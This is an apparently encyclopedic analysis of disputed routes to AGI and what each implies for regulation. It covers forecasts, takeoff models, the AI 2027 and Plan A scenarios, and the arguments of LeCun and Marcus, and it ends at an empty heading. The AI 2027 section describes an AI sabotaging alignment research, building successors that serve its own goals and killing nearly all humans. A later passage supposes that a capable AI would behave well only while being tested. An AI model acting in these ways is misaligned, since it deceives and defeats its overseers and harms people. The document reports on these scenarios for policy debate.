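# Disputes over how AGI might arise and what they mean for the urgency of regulation

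## AGI, the routes to it and why they matter for regulation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. Some researchers expect it within a few years, others not for decades. They also disagree about the route, meaning the sequence of technical and social steps by which AI would reach and pass human-level ability. The route matters to governments because it affects how long a legislature has to act, whether anyone outside the laboratories would notice AGI approaching, and whether a law could control anything along the way.

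Some writers say "pathway" instead of route, and some speak of the "evolution" of AGI. By evolution they mostly mean step-by-step development, as in the evolution of the car, rather than natural selection. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society of AI researchers, 35% of those who answered agreed that artificial evolution, which does use selection, was a promising way to build AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025).

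### What counts as AGI

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's describes the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people, while the other two require it only to match them. Microsoft's is much more demanding in the range of tasks, since it covers all of them rather than most. Fletcher and Khan add that none of the three definitions makes clear whether AI should be compared with the best human at the task, an average one, or one picked at random.

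The definition of AGI can have financial consequences. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, in a partnership where Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's work would not extend to AGI. A threshold like that gives firms a reason to hurry or postpone announcing AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. One of the stricter definitions comes from *AGI*, a primer by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including difficult projects lasting months.

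Forecasts also depend on the definition used, sometimes by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047. For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, it reached 50% in 2116.

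The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect framing. Only the first question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the second followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Even within the first definition, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the even-odds date 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, attributes the later date to economic deployment. But both questions told respondents to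 consider feasibility, not adoption, although some may have ignored this instruction.

Sarma and colleagues are more helpful when they separate three events that people tend to merge under the term AGI: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to measurably change the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

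### How developers make current models

Today's leading systems are built around large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers make these models in two stages and then use additional computing power each time a model answers.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of guesses an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the network to make the right fragment more likely. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Finally, a developer can let the finished model compute for longer before it replies, for example by having it write out a long chain of intermediate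 reasoning. This often improves the answer without changing the network.

All three use compute, or computing power, and "scaling" means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models. People who argue about whether scaling will produce AGI sometimes have different steps in mind. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), for example, argued that larger training runs were already bringing diminishing returns and that the industry had shifted its hopes to compute used when a model answers.

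Raw compute understates progress, because methods improve as well. Effective compute corrects for this: a method that needs half the compute for the same result counts as a doubling of the hardware. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate its growth from three yearly factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times more efficient:

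1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year, which would compound to a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade. The total is sensitive to each of the estimates multiplied to produce it. They cite another estimate that puts algorithmic gains at sixfold a year, which would double the total to 22.5-fold. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give 4.5-fold growth a year.

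How fast AI becomes more able also depends on how much ability each increase in effective compute adds. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth yields one step a year, which is steady and fairly slow. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think a definitive answer about the pace is impossible at present. They add that the growth rate itself could rise if AI speeds up AI research. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research.

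### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways to measure it. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

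"Slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano's test is whether a few years of extraordinary but visible change come before explosive growth.

The two measures can give different results. If a company's AI improved enormously in the laboratory before the company sold it to anyone, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but would not appear in the output figures. The researchers in the Grace survey saw some chance of a fast transition but did not expect one. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

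### Four views of the route

Four views organise most of the dispute:

- AI will soon automate its own research, and progress will then accelerate, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.
- AGI needs methods that nobody has yet invented.
- General ability will emerge from many interacting AI systems, not from a single model.
- AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, which is the thesis of the essay "AI as Normal Technology".

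More than one of these views can be true. The fourth is about what happens outside the laboratory, so a person can hold it and still expect very capable models soon. The first three can also combine; for example, automated researchers might find the missing methods. Genewein and colleagues list similar routes from AGI to superintelligence (scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents, recursive improvement) and expect that several could run in parallel.

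### How divided opinion is

Sceptics most often cite a result from the AAAI survey of March 2025, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the forecasts of company heads such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with the majority.

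The 76% figure has limitations. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about half were in North America, according to the news site The Decoder. Respondents could choose which parts of the questionnaire to answer, and only 31% answered the part on AI with physical bodies, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. The question was about a method and gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 from scaling plus one new idea could honestly have answered "unlikely".

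The survey also covered what to do about AGI. The technology site TechSpot reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist. Yet 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private entities develop it, and 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. In the section on ethics and safety, 61% picked regulation as a key strategy. Most respondents therefore supported some control over AGI, even though they opposed a halt and doubted that scaling would lead to it.

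All of these answers predate the progress of 2026. Genewein and colleagues list some of it: AI systems constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. This does not prove the 76% wrong, because the systems of 2026 owe much to reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as to size, but it is unknown how the same people would answer now. Respondents to the 2023 survey also put AI proofs of theorems fit for top mathematics journals 22 years away, according to its preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), but AI took about three years to produce them.

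Experts on a newer panel also disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report some of them. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by that year, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

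The survey date of 2047 is also suspicious because it was 24 years away when the researchers gave it. Sarma and colleagues, drawing on limited data, describe a known tendency for people to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. But forecasts do sometimes change. The same survey question had given 2060 a year earlier, and the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a lower bar for AGI, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

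Researchers also disagree about how fast they would like AI to progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35%, faster by 38% and the current speed by 27%.

### What a route means for a regulator

The route to AGI most obviously affects how soon it might arrive. Sarma and colleagues link the view that scaling and automated research will suffice to AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which calls for urgent work on safety. They link the view that new methods are needed to AGI in the mid-2030s to the 2040s, or the 2050s and beyond for the most sceptical, which leaves time to build expertise steadily or to concentrate on present-day systems. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and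 how much lead time they thought they had.

The Brookings essay shows how a policy recommendation can depend on one such belief. It argued in July 2025 that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. It concluded that policymakers should put most of their effort into nearer-term harms. Seven months later OpenAI described a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI has a commercial interest in making that claim, but the essay's premise still needed rechecking within a year. The risk that such a premise could prove wrong is the starting point for RAND's argument that acting too late may be worse than acting too early.

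How much warning governments get of AGI is a separate question from how soon it arrives. AGI could be fifteen years away and still arrive with little notice. If capabilities grow gradually and companies release each improvement, governments will see weaker systems cause trouble before stronger ones exist. If AI research speeds up inside a few laboratories, the best evidence will be in internal productivity figures and research logs, which, as Sarma and colleagues note, belong to the companies. A regulator who takes that possibility seriously would want reporting duties early, before there is much to report. A new method might give even less notice, because there would be no earlier trend to extrapolate.

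The route to AGI also affects what a regulator could control. If AGI takes enormous training runs, regulators can focus on the supply of advanced chips and the few companies that can afford them. A law can then set a compute threshold, which applies duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Sarma and colleagues think such inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but crude and open to gaming. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms really become three times more efficient each year, a developer could match today's model after three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute, and the new model could fall below the threshold.

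Other routes may not have those chokepoints. A small group with modest hardware might find the missing method. If general ability emerges from thousands of systems that different firms own and connect, an inspector could test every model without ever examining how they behave together, which is what matters. If the slow view is right, the authorities that already oversee hospitals, banks and employers hold most of the useful powers, because people in those organizations will decide what AI may do.

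## The view that AI will soon automate its own research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

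I. J. Good's argument began with a machine that outperforms people at everything. People who now expect an intelligence explosion soon need only assume that AI will become good at one job, AI research. Much of that job is writing and running code, which current models do well, and the companies that build AI are the first to gain from automating it. AI could therefore take over AI research while still being bad at many other kinds of work.

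### The steps in AI 2027

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story with dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, goes through the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

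In the story, AI automates coding first. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could manage. By early 2027, it can do nearly all of the company's programming. A supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, calls this milestone the superhuman coder, meaning AI that does the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that such coders would make algorithmic progress five times as fast. Even with many copies, the gain is no larger because programming is only one part of research. Somebody still has to decide which experiments to run, and the experiments take time and compute.

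The next step is to automate that judgement, which researchers call research taste. The supplement gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match the best human researchers. If it doesn't, the median estimate is that humans working alone would need another four years to reach that level, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. At five times the speed, four years of work takes about ten months, or less if the speed keeps rising. These figures assume no increase in the compute used for training, so the acceleration comes entirely from better software. In the story, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

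Outsiders can see little of what happens that year. China steals OpenBrain's model, which narrows the American lead and makes everyone less willing to slow down. Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research on alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend. The public learns of this when an employee resigns and leaks a memo to The New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to continue. In one ending, they continue, the AI builds successors that serve its own goals, and by 2030 it runs almost everything and kills nearly all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

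Lifland acknowledges that many details of the story are individually unlikely, and puts the chance of the AI acquiring the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. Their later policy plan is an attempt to describe such an outcome.

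### When the loop speeds up

Automating research does not guarantee an explosion. Better software gives a company more and better automated researchers, but each further improvement may also be harder to find. A simple growth model shows how the two effects compete:

growth rate of A = k × R^a / A^b

Here A is the level of the software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of hardware. The growth rate is A's percentage growth per year. R is research effort by both humans and AI, adjusted for their skill and speed, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same computers. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

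While people do the research, R does not depend on A, and harder problems slow progress unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case the two rise in proportion, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, growth speeds up. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many more would follow within the next two and a half years, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. If a equals b, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If a is less than b, each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, successive doublings take 1 year, 1.4 years, 2 years and 2.8 years. A company in that position could replace every researcher with AI and get one large jump in speed,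 but progress would then slow down.

The condition gets stricter if R rises more slowly than A. That would happen if experiments needed a great deal of compute, because better software does not create more chips. Training time also slows progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to allow for the time companies need to retrain a system before they can benefit from a new algorithm, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

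### A forecast from three numbers

The August update also forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Anyone can check the forecast with a calculator, using the speedup that AI gives programmers now, the speedup that corresponds to the Automated Coder, and the rate at which the speedup grows from one to the other.

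A speedup of 1x means that AI adds nothing, so the forecast tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the speedup is 2x now, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that full coding automation corresponds to a speedup of 20x. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, full coding automation would arrive around May 2028.

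The inputs are disputed, and other figures in the same update give quite different dates:

| Where the present speedup comes from | Speedup now | Doubling time of the excess | Doublings needed | Months to full coding automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 |
| Top of the range in a METR study | 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 |

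The dates range from spring 2027 to spring 2029, and neither extreme is very reliable. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

The doubling time matters most. If the excess doubled every ten months, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 42. The definition of full automation matters much less, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median figure in the group's more elaborate model, adds under four months. So the forecast depends heavily on several more doublings of a trend that people have measured for less than a year, partly by asking employees for their impressions.

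The group also produced forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and the three methods gave similar dates. This agreement gives Kokotajlo some confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three and concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by government intervention would not prove the forecasts wrong.

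### How the group's forecasts have moved

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to think its writers expected superhuman AI that year. They have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. This was in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

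Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the forecasts forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change, which rested on his judgement of one model rather than a new measurement of the trend, would alone bring the date forward by about six months at a doubling time of 4 months.

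The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. So even forecasters on one small team, using the same model, think full coding automation could be less than two years away or more than eight.

### Plan A

A takeoff inside a few companies would give governments little warning. The AI Futures Project presents its policy conclusion in a second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post.

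The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat, so it starts with chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a post on the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains the method. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. The two governments would order these factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the other's factories. They would find existing chips through sales records and by searching for giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them. All these chips would go into licensed data centres with monitoring equipment that engineers could have ready in one to two years. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the equipment would initially cost single-digit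 billions of dollars.

Once the chips were monitored, the two countries would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. Each would regulate its own companies, so there would be no world regulator. Companies would have to publish all their AI research except the models. This would let foreign governments check for dangerous work and help other firms catch up. In the mid-2030s, the countries would hold the limit at the level of top human experts. Companies would then run huge numbers of these AIs in guarded data centres to work on alignment, with other AIs and people monitoring them. No one would build more capable AI until the results were convincing.

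This scenario is a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion. In it, the world economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The planners do not want to wait much longer than a decade, because they expect the agreement to decay. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that lapsed in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear deal. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also reach superintelligence in secret in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms keep improving too, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could no longer find everyone able to train one.

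Some of this needs preparation well before any agreement. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the group, Marsh proposes a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them, and a kit that would limit a data centre to running approved models, so that a government could stop training there without shutting down the company's business. Marsh also wants a temporary committee of Congress with the power to summon the heads of AI companies. The case for starting now is that there are more chips to track each year, and China makes more of its own. Kokotajlo now favours regulating domestically first and inviting China to match it. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research.

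### Objections to the plan

Under Plan A, companies hold back on software while the world keeps building chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners themselves estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks (5 × 5 = 25 times faster). By 2040 it would take less than a day.

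The planners foresaw this problem, and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending an encrypted permission. If either side cheats, both lose the computers they built after the deal, and the world returns roughly to where it was before.

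Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear would protect a country that cheated, because if China bombed American data centres after an American violation, it would lose its own. To stop a quick rebuild, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A president or party leader who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Forethought would prefer to freeze chip production and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them.

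How much the stored compute matters depends on whether the growth condition holds. If software alone would cause an explosion anyway, and that explosion would almost certainly be fatal, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, Plan A could supply the missing chips and so create the danger it is meant to avert. Forethought still sympathises with the plan overall, but the objection means Plan A is a poor hedge for a government that thinks the whole theory of automated research may be wrong.

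Critics also object that the agreement lacks rules for settling disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plan describes in detail how each country could wreck the other's computers, but not how the two would decide which kinds of training to forbid. In the scenario they bargain, and the stronger side prevails. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning of an AI takeoff might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design, and that openness and deterrence would improve on the present situation even without a better design. That is a fair argument that the plan is better than no plan, but it does not explain why two rivals would sign an agreement that exposes their economies to each other before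 they know how disputes will be settled.

China might also see no need for a deal. The planners expect it to join because it is losing the race, but the LessWrong post puts the American lead at about eight months and says Chinese leaders probably would not see that as fatal. The plan's writer conceded that a closer race would give China less reason to sign, but added that it would give America more. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the two sides' interests may not overlap at all, because Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would refuse for the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments.

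Kokotajlo answers that each country has a selfish reason for restraint, because its own AI, unlike its nuclear missiles, might turn on it, and because a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. He compares the arrangement to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which coordinated constantly even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The comparison works only if leaders in both countries come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy, and the critics doubt that they will.

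The plan also creates a risk of surveillance, since governments would have physical access to nearly all AI computing when people use AI for nearly everything. The writer who answered the LessWrong post said that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of use were private and if companies could keep releasing models for anyone to download. He argued that the alternatives, with fewer companies and less openness, would be worse.

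The technical side looks more promising than the politics. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Presidents Trump and Xi set up talks on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", along with a channel for incidents. Such talks could help prepare for limits on AI, but they do not impose any.

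The planners put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He told Axios in *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right policy, even if the audience probably won't listen.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the stronger claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or when.

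Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers do not write a model's goals into it. Training only makes good behaviour more likely in the situations the model meets, and many different sets of goals could produce that behaviour. Those goals would lead to different behaviour in new situations, especially once the AI was powerful enough to have options it never had in training. The two compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that invented contraception. A superintelligence with goals even somewhat different from human ones would have reason to take the energy and materials that people need to live, and would be able to do so. Developers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would survive it.

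The step from flawed goals to certain death is the most disputed. AI developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, retrain it and to some extent look inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable enough AI would behave well while people were testing it. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this, because the claim is about systems nobody has built. Kokotajlo shares much of the worry and thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. But he also thinks a well-run decade with expert-level AI researchers would probably be enough to solve the problem.

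Yudkowsky and Soares reject that use of AI. They think people would already have to trust any AI able to solve alignment, and would have no way to know whether its solution was honest. Plan A relies instead on containing the AI with guarded buildings, constant monitoring, and connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether people can get honest alignment research from an AI they do not trust.

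It also explains why one camp asks for a delay and the other for a ban. Ten more years help only if someone uses them to find a reliable method, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect anyone to find one by building ever more capable AI in the meantime. A treaty proposal from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs, track chips and allow people to keep using today's AI. It resembles Plan A in these respects, but it would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish their research. Under a ban, publishing such research would be dangerous because more efficient algorithms would let developers train more capable AI within the cap.

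The halt would have no set end date and would last until developers could proceed without these risks. The case for a ban therefore depends much less on forecasts than the case for Plan A does. If the AI Futures Project's forecast turned out to be twenty years too early, governments would have longer to negotiate a ban, but on this argument they would still need one.

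## The view that AGI needs methods not yet invented

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* and Plan A assume that today's methods can at least produce AI that automates research, and that this AI would then find whatever else was missing. Many researchers doubt that today's methods can get that far. Most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and two well-known sceptics have argued this for years. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks they lack explicit rules. LeCun and Marcus want very different things from governments.

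### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he disputes how they will get there. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he explains that predicting the next word works because the number of possible words is finite. A model cannot predict exactly which word comes next, but it can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for all the possible next frames of a video. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable anyway. Some developers have cut images into small squares and treated the squares like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well.

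By a world model, LeCun means something that predicts what an action will lead to:

next state = f(present state, action)

A machine with such a model can plan by predicting the results of many sequences of actions and choosing the one expected to end closest to the goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. A pure language model produces one fragment of text after another and does not search for the best answer. LeCun acknowledges that newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick one, which he calls a very primitive form of search.

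He also thinks companies cannot fix the problem by training on more questions and answers, because there are infinitely many questions. A model that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Babies, by contrast, learn about gravity by around ten months, before they can read or hold a conversation. They learn partly by throwing toys from a high chair and watching them fall.

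LeCun allows two exceptions, coding and mathematics. In a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that language models are smart in these fields and can invent new things there "a little bit". In both fields the reasoning is closely tied to language, and a computer can check the result. "A little bit" now looks like an understatement, given the Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent results.

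These exceptions matter because much of AI research is coding. Language models could help researchers find the world models LeCun wants, and his route to AGI would then merge with the one in *AI 2027*. LeCun is right that this won't happen soon only if the rest of the research, such as choosing which idea to pursue, is hard to automate because no program can check it.

### How LeCun's alternative learns

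LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It also learns by prediction, but it predicts a simplified description of what will happen instead of every detail.

Suppose the training data are videos of a ball rolling past a tree. One network, the encoder E, turns each frame into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor P, takes the representation of a frame x and an action a, such as a push, and predicts the representation of a later frame y. Training reduces the error:

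error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

A model that had to reproduce the whole frame would need to predict every leaf correctly. Here the encoder can reduce the error by leaving out the leaves and keeping the ball's position and speed. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

The system can reach zero prediction error without learning anything if the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame. This is called collapse, and LeCun names it as the main difficulty. Training must therefore also push the encoder to keep as much information about the frame as it can. Ideally, an encoder trained to do this while keeping prediction error low retains only the information that is useful for prediction.

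Long plans need several levels of representation. Lower levels would make detailed predictions over short periods, and higher levels would make vaguer predictions over longer ones, just as someone planning a journey thinks about trains rather than leg muscles. LeCun admits that how a machine should decide which level to use is "a different story".

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which develops world models. In March 2026 the company announced about €890 million in early funding and said it planned partnerships in robotics, wearable devices and manufacturing (Knees and Holtermann, 2026, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*). At a conference in Paris that July, LeCun argued that a small child learns more about how things work by looking around than a chatbot learns by reading the whole internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).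 He now has a financial stake in that claim, just as the heads of the language-model companies have a stake in the opposite one.

### Marcus's case for rules and symbols

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn to handle cases that resemble their training examples, while much of human thought involves applying a rule to any case. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* illustrates this with a small network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees these examples guesses the rule "repeat the input" and copies 1111 as 1111. The network has never had to produce a 1 in the last place, so it answers 1110.

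Marcus would combine neural networks with a system that stores facts and rules explicitly. The network would do what it is good at, such as recognising objects and suggesting ideas. The explicit system would apply rules containing variables, like "for any x, return x", which work for every value of x, even values that did not appear in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry works roughly this way. A language model suggests lines and points to add to a geometry problem, and a program derives the consequences using fixed rules of logic.

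Many chatbots now write and run programs to do arithmetic, which Marcus counts in favour of his view. But if a language model can run a rule-following program whenever it needs one, developers may be able to add what Marcus thinks is missing without replacing the model, which would make the gap less of an obstacle to AGI.

LeCun would not be satisfied with that. He agrees with the other sceptic that something is missing, but he thinks a machine should search for answers in abstract representations made of continuous numbers, not in words or other symbols.

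### Extending the present approach or replacing it

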